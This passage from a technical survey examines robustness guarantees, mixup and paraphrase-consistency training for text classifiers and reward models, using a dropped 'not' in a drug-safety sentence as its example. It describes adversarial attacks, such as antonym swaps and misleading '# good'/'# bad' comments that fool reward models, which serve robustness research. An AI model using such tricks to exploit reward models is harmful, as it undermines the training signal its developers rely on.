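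Dividing each layer's output by its constant during training made the limit 1. On AG-News, a collection of news texts to sort by topic, the most accurate network trained this way was right 74.80% of the time. For 38.80% of the texts, it was right and provably stayed right after any one-character edit. For two edits, the figure was 13.93%. The proofs understate the network's robustness, since testing every one-character edit showed that it withstood all of them on 62.07% of the texts.

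Deleting "not" and a space takes four edits, so few of these AG-News certificates would cover it. But one edit changes "It is not safe" into "It is now safe". A one-edit certificate for text A would prove that the classifier gives the warning and this false reassurance the same label.

Another experiment shows how easily a smoothness target rewards insensitivity. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Instead of fixing the constant at 1, they added a penalty on it to the training loss. "Verified accuracy" is the share of sentences that the network labelled correctly and for which the proof succeeded.

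| Training | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 129.1 | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 37.7 | 86.2% | 0.0% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 8.8 | 81.6% | 0.1% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 57.5% | 34.1% |
| Bound fixed at 1 | 1.0 | 66.6% | 7.2% |

Giving every sentence the same label would be right 55.7% of the time, and the network with by far the highest verified accuracy was barely more accurate than that. With another way of measuring the vectors, the strongest penalty gave 56.2% accuracy and 55.7% verified accuracy, so nearly all of the network's correct predictions were certified even though it was almost useless as a classifier.

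Longer texts were easier to certify, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues find reasonable because changing one character is likely to affect the meaning of a long text less. That seems right for the topic of a news story, but a missing "not" can be just as dangerous in a long medical answer as in a short one. Their experiments used networks with a single convolutional layer, and their method does not cover transformers. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such guarantees, still describes the method as a first step for language.

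*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) obtained certificates for a transformer, RoBERTa, without calculating a Lipschitz constant. It deletes most of a text's words at random, has the classifier label the rest, repeats this thousands of times and takes the most common label. If it deletes 90% of the words, any given word is missing from about 90% of the copies. Changing that word doesn't affect those copies, so an attacker who changes it can shift a label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points.

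Changing $r$ words can move an answer's share of the vote by at most $1-0.9^r$. In the worst case, the leading answer loses that much and the runner-up gains it, so the leading answer is guaranteed to stay ahead if its lead is more than $2(1-0.9^r)$. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote guarantees the answer against changes to at most six words. The shares are estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee is statistical, with 95% confidence.

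On film reviews averaging 231 words, the median certificate covered two words. Accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 93.5% for ordinary RoBERTa. Huang and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have fallen because single words such as "not" are important in judging sentiment, and they acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks. In a long review, one "not" often doesn't change the overall verdict, so many of these certificates may be harmless.

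Text A has only nine words. After 90% deletion, fewer than one remains on average, and "not" and "safe" both survive in one copy out of a hundred, so the vote can hardly depend on that combination. *AdaptDel* (2025), a later method based on random deletion, uses an adaptable deletion rate but gives the same guarantee of an unchanged answer, and neither method checks whether the answer should change.

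### Synonyms and antonyms

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) tested whether training a language model to be robust to synonyms makes it worse at noticing opposites. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two small transformers from before the era of chatbots. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and, in a second task, whether two questions were duplicates.

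A synonym attack replaced any number of words with supposed synonyms and succeeded if the model's answer changed. An antonym attack replaced one word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. For example, BERT correctly labelled two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. After an antonym attack changed one question to ask about the "sameness" instead, BERT still labelled them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

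To make the models smoother, Chen and colleagues used SAFER, which randomly replaces words with synonyms throughout training while keeping the label. They also tested A2T, a form of adversarial training that uses synonym attacks on the model itself. The table shows how often each attack succeeded on the first task, and its last row gives the results for their own remedy.

| Training | BERT, synonyms | BERT, antonyms | RoBERTa, synonyms | RoBERTa, antonyms |
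|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced (triplet loss) | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER cut the success of synonym attacks by more than two thirds but made antonym attacks more successful. Accuracy on unaltered sentences fell by only 0.2 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa, so it gave little sign of the problem. The same trade-off appeared on the question task, where antonym success against BERT rose from 44.9% to 50.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute the trade-off to distance-oracle misalignment, since a text with one antonym can be closer to the original than a text with several synonyms.

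However, the antonym attack already succeeded more than half the time without SAFER, which raised its success rate by only 6 to 11 points. A2T made BERT considerably more robust to synonyms without making it worse on antonyms, and on the question task it even reduced the antonym attack's success rate, to 36.3%. The trade-off therefore depends on how developers train for robustness, and perhaps on how strongly they do so.

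The choice of synonyms may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues took them from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, keeping those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In GloVe, "cheaper" is a neighbour of "expensive". If some opposites passed the threshold, SAFER directly trained the models to treat them as interchangeable, and part of the rise in antonym success came from a bad list of synonyms rather than from smoothness itself.

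The results were less consistent for negation than for antonyms. When the attack added or removed a "not", SAFER made BERT and RoBERTa more vulnerable on the question task, but Chen and colleagues found no significant trade-off on the first task.

Their remedy uses both kinds of edit. For each training text $x$, it creates a version $x_s$ with synonyms and a version $x_a$ with an antonym. To the usual classification loss it adds a multiple of

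$$\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s) + m - d(x,x_a)\big)$$

where $d$ is a distance between the model's internal states, based on cosine similarity, and $m$ is a margin that they set to 1. If the synonym version is 0.1 away and the antonym version 0.2, this term is 0.9. Training reduces it by pulling the synonym version closer and pushing the antonym version away. It reaches zero only when the antonym version is farther away by the full margin. An alternative, the pairwise loss, treats the two distances separately and gave similar results on the first task, though it was usually somewhat weaker against antonyms.

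Balanced training made both attacks less successful than they were under normal training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the question task, the success rate of antonym attacks against BERT fell from 44.9% to 16.2%. But the models were still far more vulnerable to synonym attacks than models trained with SAFER, so balanced training reduced the conflict but did not remove it.

The antonym figures are weakened by a problem that Chen and colleagues acknowledge: swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the correct label. In their example, "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should do something outdoors, and it still does if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer in such a case is right, but the test counts a successful attack, and balanced training pushes apart two texts that deserve the same label. To reduce the problem, they chose tasks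 where an antonym usually changes the label and left out the types of pairs whose labels were least likely to change.

They also tested balanced training only on antonym swaps like those in the training data, so the results don't show whether it would help a model detect a missing "not" or a wrong dose.

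## Mixup and vicinal risk

SAFER, the synonym training that made BERT worse at detecting opposites, gives every altered copy of a text the label of the original. Most data augmentation works this way, on the assumption that the correct label stays the same near a training example. The theory of vicinal risk expresses that assumption as a formula. Mixup, another popular augmentation method, changes the label together with the input, so it could in principle handle minimal pairs better.

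### One label for a whole neighbourhood

Ordinary training minimises the empirical risk, the average loss over the training examples:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_i$ an example, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ the loss. A large network can bring this average close to zero by memorising the examples, and the formula puts no constraint on what the network does between them. Chapelle, Weston and colleagues (2000), in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, replaced each example with a cloud of inputs around it, $P_{x_i}$, and averaged the loss over the cloud:

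$$R_{\text{vic}}(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \int \ell\big(f(x),y_i\big)\,dP_{x_i}(x)$$

Every input $x$ in the cloud gets the same label $y_i$, so choosing the cloud means deciding in advance where the meaning stays constant. This is fairly easy for handwritten characters, because a slightly shifted or rotated 8 is still an 8, and Chapelle and colleagues describe clouds that stretch furthest in directions like these, which don't change the label. *Generalization Bounds for Vicinal Risk Minimization Principle* (2018) defines the neighbourhood as all inputs within some radius of the example under a chosen distance. With text, even a radius of one word around text A ("It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin") includes text B, which lacks the "not".

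Vicinal risk is also closely related to a limit on slope. Take a linear scorer $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, squared error, and a cloud made by adding Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Averaging over the noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_i+\epsilon)-y_i)^2\big]=(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The length $\lVert w\rVert$ is the scorer's Lipschitz constant. So in this case, training on the cloud is ridge regression, which is ordinary training plus a penalty on steepness. The penalty applies equally in all directions, including the one from A to B.

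Sampling from the cloud around each response can shrink the learned reward gap between two responses. Suppose annotators always prefer A to B, and a draw from either response's cloud is the other response with probability $q$ and the original otherwise. The training data then has A beating B with probability $(1-q)^2$ and B beating A with probability $q^2$. The rest of the time, it compares a text with itself. The reward gap that minimizes the expected loss is $2\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which is 4.4 for $q=0.1$, 2.2 for $q=0.25$ and zero for $q=0.5$.

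Chapelle and colleagues also tried setting each cloud's width in proportion to the average distance from its centre to the five nearest training examples. On a breast cancer dataset with only 10 training examples, this lowered the error from 10.8% with the best single width to 9.6%. With 80 examples, it lowered the error from 3.9% to 3.7%. Something similar might shrink the cloud around A, but only if the training data already contained close neighbours such as B. Without them, the cloud could still cover B.

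### Mixing the labels too

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, objected that ordinary augmentation assumes that neighbours share a class and says nothing about the space between classes. Their method draws two training examples at random and averages both the inputs and the labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

If $x_i$ shows a cat, $x_j$ shows a dog and $\lambda$ is 0.7, mixup superimposes the two pictures and trains the network to output 70% cat and 30% dog. Each $\lambda$ is drawn at random from a Beta distribution with both parameters set to $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, all weights between 0 and 1 are equally likely. At $\alpha=0.2$, one of the two examples gets at least 95% of the weight in about 58% of draws. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the draw becomes an even choice between 0 and 1, and mixup reduces to ordinary training,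 as *Mixup Regularization* (2025) explains.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, mixup cut the error of one network from 5.53% to 4.24%. Mixing only the inputs, and keeping the label of whichever picture had more weight, gave 5.17%. Adding Gaussian noise to the pictures without changing the labels gave between 5.53% and 7.16%, with higher error at higher noise levels. Most of mixup's advantage here came from mixing the labels as well as the inputs. The gain in robustness was less impressive. On ImageNet, a one-step attack fooled the mixup network 75.2% of the time, compared with 90.7% for a network trained without mixup, but a ten-step attack still fooled the mixup network 99.6% of the time.

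Words like "safe" and "dangerous" can't be averaged directly, so researchers mix the numbers that represent text inside a model. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes versions that mix word embeddings and versions that mix sentence embeddings. A third option, called manifold mixup, mixes representations in the hidden layers.

The choice affects which texts count as close. If mixup combines word embeddings position by position, A and B are far apart, because deleting "not" shifts every later word. Sentence embeddings avoid this misalignment and often put a sentence very near its negation. Depth may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' network for photographs has successive blocks of layers. Mixing just before the first block did nearly as well as mixing the pictures themselves, but mixing just before the fourth gave an error of 5.95%, worse than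 no mixing.

### The slope between two examples

Suppose a scorer should give 0 to one example and 1 to another, and that the two are a distance $D$ apart in whatever space the mixing takes place. If $\lambda$, the weight on the second example, rises by 0.1, the mixed input moves $0.1D$ towards it and the target rises by 0.1. The target slope along the line is therefore

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1\,D}=\frac1D$$

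and $g/D$ if the labels differ by $g$ instead of 1.

No function that fits both examples can have a Lipschitz constant below $1/D$. Mixup trains the scorer to change at a constant rate between the two examples, no faster than their labels require. A fixed Lipschitz limit, by contrast, can be too low for the scorer to fit both examples.

Suppose an embedding places the warfarin texts as the model gte-base placed the polar bear headlines, with the reversal 0.35 from A and the paraphrase 0.60 from A. An unrelated text whose embedding is at right angles to A's would be 1.41 away. Suppose also that the scorer gives good answers 1 and bad ones 0.

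| A mixed with | Distance | Labels | Target slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, the reversal | 0.35 | 1 and 0 | 2.9 |
| C, the paraphrase | 0.60 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| A bad answer to another question | 1.41 | 1 and 0 | 0.7 |

A good scorer should have all of these slopes. They are compatible because an embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and a function can be steep in one direction and flat in another. So mixup need not make a scorer ignore the word "not".

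But random mixing almost never draws A and B together. In a dataset of 100,000 texts, the chance that A's partner is B is about 1 in 100,000. Even if the dataset contained 1,000 minimal pairs, mixup would mix the two texts of some pair only about once in every 50 passes through the data. Nearly all the lines mixup trains on are long and have gentle slopes or none. This matches Zhang and colleagues' finding that mixup networks have smaller gradients between training examples. How the scorer behaves on the short line from A to B depends mostly on how well it fits the two texts themselves, and on whether the gentle slopes carry over to directions where mixup never trained it.

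In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. An ordinary network memorised nearly all the wrong labels and ended with a test error of 16.6%. A mixup network with $\alpha=8$ failed to fit 86% of them and ended at 6.4%. This resistance to wrong labels would be useful for preference data, because annotators make mistakes. But a rare minimal pair looks much like a mistake, since B is nearly identical to good answers and has the opposite label, so a mixup scorer might fail to learn it too. The comparison isn't exact, because a thousand sentences that become wrong when they lose a "not" share a pattern that a model can learn, unlike random labels.

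### When a mixed point is a real example

The slope derivation uses only the two ends of the line, but a mixed input between them may coincide with a valid input that has a different label. *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization* (Guo, Mao and Zhang, 2018) calls this manifold intrusion, where the data manifold is the set of all valid inputs. For example, an equal mixture of a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 can look like an 8. Mixup labels it half 1 and half 5, while the dataset has similar pictures labelled 8.

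Guo and colleagues prove that mixup's label must conflict with the true label whenever a mixture of two differently labelled examples is itself a valid input. This is because every valid input has exactly one class, but the mixture's label is split between two. No classifier can fit both labels at the same point, so training underfits. To avoid this, they trained an extra network to choose how strongly to mix each set of examples.

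Mixing two examples with the same label can also cause intrusion. In *GenLabel*, Sohn, Shang and colleagues (2022) give an example with three points on a line, where −1 and 1 belong to one class and 0 belongs to the other. Mixing the outer points equally gives 0, with the wrong label. For the simple classifier they study, this mixing reduced the margin, its confidence in the correct class, from 1/2 to 7/16. On an artificial dataset called Two-circle, mixup lowered accuracy by about 34 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

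The warfarin sentences can form the same pattern. In A, the combination is described as not safe, and another good answer might read "It is dangerous to take ibuprofen with warfarin". Each is one word away from B, in which the combination is described as safe. If an embedding reflected those edits, a point between the two warnings could land near B, and mixup would label that point as a good answer.

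However, the proof is weaker for reward models because quality comes in degrees. Unlike a digit, which can't be half 1 and half 5, an answer can deserve an intermediate score. For example, "It may not be safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin" is weaker than A and far better than B. A mixed score would conflict with such an answer only if it differed from the score the answer deserves.

### Sentences from mixed embeddings

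People can see an intrusion in pictures, and to make intrusions visible in text too, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) translated mixed embeddings back into sentences in *inversedMixup*. Their classifier, BERT, turns a sentence into one embedding. A small network, the adaptor, converts this embedding into an input for a larger language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They first trained the adaptor on unlabelled text so that the language model could reproduce a sentence from its embedding, then refined the adaptor and the classifier on the labelled task. Finally, they mixed the embeddings of two labelled sentences and had the language model turn the mixture into a sentence.

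Kong and colleagues examined intrusion on TREC, a set of questions sorted by the kind of answer they call for. In one case they mixed, in equal parts, a question about what the Milky Way is, which calls for a description, and one about the year Mercury was discovered, which calls for a number. The result, "What is the name of this planet?", calls for the name of a thing, so neither original label fits. They call this outside intrusion. In inside intrusion, the new sentence clearly belongs to one of the two original classes, so a split label is wrong. For example, mixing a question about the location of a battle with one about the word for a newborn kangaroo produced a question about the name of a North American animal, which belongs to the same class as the kangaroo question.

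Kong and colleagues then used GPT-4o to judge whether the mixed label suited each of 100 such sentences. They found intrusion widespread at every mixing ratio, though it was most common near equal mixtures and became rarer as one sentence received more of the weight. In one example, a question about a state's motto, weighted at 90% and mixed with 10% of a question about Elvis Presley's age at death, became a question about the motto of the US Air Force, and its class changed from location to description.

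The method probably overstates the problem, because a language model turns every embedding into a fluent question, and nearly every fluent question has one clear type. An equal mixture is therefore almost certain to show inside intrusion, whether or not the mixed embedding was near that of a real sentence. Outside intrusion is stronger evidence of the problem, though the language model may also have introduced some of the change.

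As a remedy, the language model replaces each new sentence's mixed label with a single label based on its text. Classifiers trained on these labels were better than those trained on mixed labels at every ratio tested. The table shows accuracy over ten runs with one training example per class and with the full training sets. inversedMixup includes the relabelling.

| Task and training data | No augmentation | Mixup of embeddings | inversedMixup |
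|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo questions, one per class | 47.7% | 51.6% | 54.9% |
| TREC, one per class | 36.8% | 37.7% | 41.6% |
| AG News, one per class | 70.1% | 76.4% | 77.7% |
| Yahoo questions, full | 69.1% | 67.9% | 70.3% |
| TREC, full | 96.0% | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| AG News, full | 90.0% | 89.0% | 89.7% |

Ordinary mixup helped when training examples were scarce. With the full training sets, it did slightly worse than no augmentation on all three tasks, though the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. Relabelling made up most or all of the shortfall.

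The same remedy is possible for a reward model, but it needs a judge that can tell whether a decoded sentence is a good answer. If the midpoint between A and B decoded to A or B, the judge would have to detect the "not". A judge that does so reliably could label ordinary minimal pairs without mixing.

### Giving nearby pairs more weight

Long lines are more likely to cross other classes, so Local Mixup gives them less weight. The method, from *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (Baena, Drumetz and Gripon, 2022), multiplies the loss on each mixed example by a weight that depends on the distance $D$ between the two originals. The weight can be all or nothing, based on a cut-off distance or a fixed number of nearest neighbours, or it can decay as $e^{-aD}$, where $a$ sets the rate.

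| Pictures | Ordinary training | Mixup | Local Mixup, gradual weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.98% | 4.13% | 4.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6.20% | 6.36% | 5.97% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.01% | 8.31% | 8.20% |

Local Mixup has slightly lower error rates in these results, but Baena and colleagues chose $a$ by measuring error on the test pictures. Hard cut-offs did not beat mixup, and in some cases they did not beat even ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10. Mixing each picture only with one of its 200 nearest neighbours gave an error of 4.98%, compared with 4.24% for random partners. Distant pairs seem to help generalisation even though some of them cause intrusion.

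There is theoretical support for favouring close pairs. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, prove that the probability of a wrong mixed label is at least

$$\frac{\min(\lambda,1-\lambda)}{R}\,W$$

where $W$ is a distance between the two classes as a whole and $R$ is the greatest distance between any two inputs. For an equal mixture of classes half as far apart as $R$, at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. They also found that mixing only pairs closer than the median distance gave better calibration, meaning that the network's stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely, than mixing only the more distant ones. They criticise Local Mixup for throwing away the variety that distant pairs provide. Their own method keeps every pair but mixes the distant ones less strongly.

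Local Mixup looks promising at first for minimal pairs. A and B are very close, so there is little room between them for a third text with another label, and Local Mixup gives their line a high weight. With $a=3$ and the distances assumed above, a mixture of A and B would count 24 times as much as a mixture of A with the unrelated text. Under most text distances, a reversal is often closer to the original than a paraphrase is. This flaw is useful here because it would give the steep line from A to B more weight than the flat one from A to C.

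However, a weight has no effect on a pair that is never drawn. Weighting the A–B line 24 times as heavily does not make up for 1 in 100,000 odds of drawing the pair, and B must already be in the dataset with its own label. Developers would have to put both halves of each minimal pair in the same batch and mix them deliberately. Baena and colleagues did not do this when they tested Local Mixup, and they used only images and artificial points.

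They also show that mixup can make a classifier steeper as well as smoother. In CIFAR-10, a classifier that separates the closest two pictures of different classes must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.073. When mixtures of pictures from the same class count as members of that class, the minimum rises to 0.11, because some mixtures lie closer to another class than any original picture does. A cut-off distance keeps the minimum lower. Mixing good answers could likewise force a steeper drop in reward towards a nearby bad answer, if the bad answer is in the training data.

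### Mixup and preference data

No published experiment appears to test whether mixup changes how a text reward model responds to an added "not" or any other edit that changes meaning. Very few studies seem to have trained a text reward model with mixup at all, though two related methods come fairly close.

*Limited Preference Data?* (2025) creates artificial preference pairs in embedding space. A small network, trained on real and artificial pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, converts each embedding to a reward. The network did better than reward models fully fine-tuned on artificially varied text, and needed much less computation. In each artificial pair, one embedding is definitely the better one, so the method resembles vicinal risk more than mixup. If an artificial variation on the preferred answer landed close to the rejected one, training would still treat it as the better answer.

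*MergeMix* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies mixup to preference training for models that read both pictures and text, mixing only the pictures. In each preference pair, the winner is a question with its clean picture and reference answer, and the loser is the same question and answer with a mixed picture. The method trains the policy directly, without a reward model, to give the answer a higher probability with the clean picture than with the mixed one. The margin, on a scaled average of log-probabilities per token, is $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the original picture that the mixed one keeps. A mixed picture that keeps 90% of the original requires a margin of 0.1, and one that keeps half requires 0.5.

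This rule makes sense for pictures, where a little mixing usually does little damage, but it would be badly wrong for words. B keeps eight of A's nine words, so the rule would give them a margin of about 0.11, while the annotators' nearly unanimous agreement implies a reward gap of 4.6.

Anyone who wanted to test mixup on a text reward model would also have to decide where to mix. The last layer is the simplest place, but it would achieve little. It computes the score as $r(h)=w\cdot h+b$ from the internal state $h$, so for any two states

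$$r\big(\lambda h_1+(1-\lambda)h_2\big)=\lambda r(h_1)+(1-\lambda)r(h_2)$$

The score already changes evenly along the line, whatever the weights are, so mixing has to happen in an earlier layer to affect how the score changes between two texts.

Mixing the labels is also difficult because annotators compare responses instead of scoring them. Suppose 99% of annotators prefer A to B, and an equal mixture of A and B is then compared with B. If the score changes evenly between B and A, the mixture is 2.3 points above B and should win 91% of the time. If the labels change evenly instead, the target is 74.5%, halfway between 99% for A against B and 50% for B against itself, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.1 points. The other 3.5 points of the gap between A and B would then have to fall in the half of the line nearest A, so the score would change fastest where a good answer begins to go wrong.

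## What tests show about reward models

Researchers have tested how often ordinary reward models change their scores when they shouldn't, which affects how strong the case for smoothing is, and how well they detect edits that matter, which affects how dangerous smoothing is. One group also trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike and compared it with a standard one. This comparison is the most direct evidence on the drawbacks of that kind of smoothness.

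### Edits that should not change the ranking

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* from RewardBench, a widely used test in which each item has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. They wrote 28 transformations that should preserve the meaning of the texts, or at least the ranking of the two responses. They then counted how often ten leading reward models of late 2024 still scored the better response higher. They compared rankings instead of raw scores because few edits leave quality unchanged. For example, putting ten quotation marks on each side of an answer makes it uglier and might justify a lower score, but doing the same to both answers should not change which one ranks higher.

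In one transformation, the language model Llama-3-70B paraphrases the prompt and both responses. Another swaps the answer formats in RewardBench's maths items, where, by accident, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always puts it under the heading "# Answer". A third adds the comment "# bad" after every line of a correct Python program and "# good" after every line of a faulty one, which doesn't change what either program does. The table shows the accuracy of four of the models before and after each change, where guessing would give 50%.

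| Transformation | Skywork, 8 billion | InternLM2, 20 billion | Skywork, 27 billion | Skywork Critic, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 88% → 80% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Swapped answer formats | 95% → 73% | 94% → 95% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments | 93% → 22% | 96% → 56% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

The misleading comments are a deliberate attack. Nine of the ten models lost at most 7 points when both programs had "# bad" on every line, so most of the loss came from labeling the two programs differently rather than from the added comments themselves. The paraphrases are more worrying, because a policy produces new wordings all the time without anyone trying to deceive the reward model.

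At least one of the 28 transformations can reverse a text's meaning. Word deletion removes one random word from the prompt and one from each response, so it has a one-in-nine chance of turning text A ("It is not safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin") into text B, which lacks the "not". Wu and colleagues discarded altered texts whose embedding similarity to the original was below 0.7, but a sentence and its negation often score above 0.9. No model lost more than 4 points under word deletion. The benchmark counts this as robustness, although in a few items the models may have failed to detect a change in meaning.

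Raw scores often changed a lot even when the ranking stayed the same. Ranking accuracy doesn't measure these changes, but they are relevant to specificity, the probability that equally good responses get the same score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a study of causal augmentation (training on edits that do and do not change the meaning), also uses reWordBench for evaluation. *Reward Auditor* (2025) is a similar test suite that uses typos and changes to spacing, emphasis and style.

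Newer tests show the same weakness. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on responses in different styles, using several wordings of each prompt. The best model ranked 69.97% of pairs correctly. The results also showed a tension between accuracy and consistency, mainly in models that write out their judgement.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested five process reward models, which score a solution step by step, on 4,687 solutions to maths problems. Adding steps that only restated or re-checked earlier ones raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% for 47.6% of the solutions. If a solution's score is the average of its step scores, the effect follows from arithmetic. Let $k$ original steps average $\bar r$ and $m$ added steps average $\bar r_{\text{add}}$. The score then changes by

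$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{add}}-\bar r)$$

Adding five restatements that average 0.8 to five steps that average 0.6 raises the overall average to 0.7. Restatements are easy to get right, so a model may well score them higher than the harder steps.

Shihab and colleagues also reordered only steps that did not depend on one another. Human reviewers still found that 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions were no longer coherent, compared with 1.1% of solutions padded with phrases such as "clearly". The team removed the invalid cases, but the result shows that edits meant to preserve meaning can easily fail to do so.

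### A penalty for scoring paraphrases differently

Wu and colleagues then tried to cure the oversensitivity. Their training data, HelpSteer2, contains human grades for individual responses instead of choices between two, so the ordinary loss is the squared difference between the score and the grade $s$. Llama-3-70B wrote a paraphrase $\tilde y$ of every response $y$, and the consistency penalty is the second term in

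$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

The researchers set the weight $\alpha$ to 10. If text A scores 3.0 and its paraphrase, text C, scores 2.5, the penalty is $10\times 0.5^2=2.5$, which equals the loss from missing the grade by about 1.6 points. In early trials, paraphrasing the prompts as well had given worse results, so they left the prompts unchanged.

Nothing in this loss refers to B. The penalty can still change how the model reacts to a missing "not", because the same weights produce every score. Suppose the model has only one feature to work with, equal to the true grade plus an error that takes a new random value with every paraphrase. The grades have mean 0 and variance $V$, the error has mean 0 and variance $v$, and the score is $c$ times the feature. The expected loss is then

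$$(1-c)^2V+c^2v+2\alpha c^2v,\qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad c=\frac{V}{V+(1+2\alpha)v}$$

With $v=V/10$, the best $c$ is 0.91 without the penalty and 0.32 with $\alpha=10$. The penalty reduces all scores by almost two thirds without changing their ranking, so a fair comparison has to account for scale here too.

When a reward model has several features, the penalty also moves weight from those that vary between paraphrases to those that stay the same. Developers want this if the unstable feature rewards certain phrases, but the model loses something useful if that feature detects mistakes, even if only in familiar wording.

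The penalty's effect also depends heavily on whether the paraphrases preserve meaning. If Llama turned "generally safe" into "safe", the penalty would train the reward model to give the hedged and unhedged claims the same score. Wu and colleagues asked for exactly the same meaning and made small manual checks, but they couldn't guarantee that every paraphrase kept it.

Their results show the trade-off fairly fully. "Original" is accuracy on the unaltered RewardBench items, "transformed" is accuracy on the altered ones, and "lost" is the difference in percentage points. Each cell gives the standard model's figure first and the penalised model's second.

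| Category | Original | Transformed | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The last column makes the penalty look better than it is, because a model can lose less accuracy under transformation simply by being less accurate on the original items. On Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtler differences, the loss shrank by 7.9 points, but more than half of that came from lower accuracy on the original items. On Safety, the entire reduction came from lower original accuracy, and the penalised model was also less accurate on the transformed items. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because HelpSteer2 has no examples aimed at safety. The gains on Chat and Reasoning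 are more convincing, since most of them came from higher accuracy on the transformed items.

Training applied the penalty to paraphrases, but this did not always reduce the accuracy lost to them. That loss fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard, and it rose from 4.9 to 5.5 on Reasoning. Most of the robustness gained on Chat Hard and Reasoning was against changes that never appeared in training, such as typos and distracting text, and this wider effect is the best argument for the method.

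As a control, Wu and colleagues trained a third model on the same paraphrases as ordinary extra examples, giving each the grade of its original and applying no penalty for unequal scores. This model's original accuracy was 93.0% on Chat, 67.5% on Chat Hard, 79.8% on Safety and 85.2% on Reasoning. Most of the decline on Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning therefore appeared with the paraphrases alone, and the penalty accounted for most of it only on Chat.

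### Whether the policy's answers improve

Wu and colleagues tested whether reward models with better benchmark scores also improve a policy's answers. They sampled 64 responses to each prompt and used each reward model to pick one. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned the policy on the responses picked this way. Llama-3-70B then compared the results and preferred the answers chosen with the penalised reward model in up to 59% of cases.

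Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers, so the team repeated the comparison on pairs that differed in length by at most three tokens. The penalised model won 58% and 57% of these in the two best-of-64 settings and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure is based on only 100 to 250 pairs, which gives a standard error of 3 to 5 points, so the 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. The judge was also the model that wrote the paraphrases, so it may miss errors they contain. If the penalised reward model had become less sensitive to small factual errors, the comparison would not have revealed this if the judge missed the same errors.

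Still, these results are evidence against the concern that the smooth reward model had become seriously insensitive to quality. A model that insensitive would have been poor at picking from 64 candidates, and this one was slightly better than the standard model. But few of those candidates are likely to have formed minimal pairs, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases in which one word determines which response is better.

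### Overfitting or lost sensitivity?

Wu and colleagues think accuracy on the original items fell because the old figures were too high. A benchmark contains accidental clues, and a model that relies on them looks better than it is. The boxed answers are one example, since swapping the formats took 22 points off one model's accuracy. If the penalty weakens this reliance, original accuracy should fall even though the model's judgement is no worse. They therefore treat transformed accuracy as the better guide to quality, and it rose in three of the four categories.

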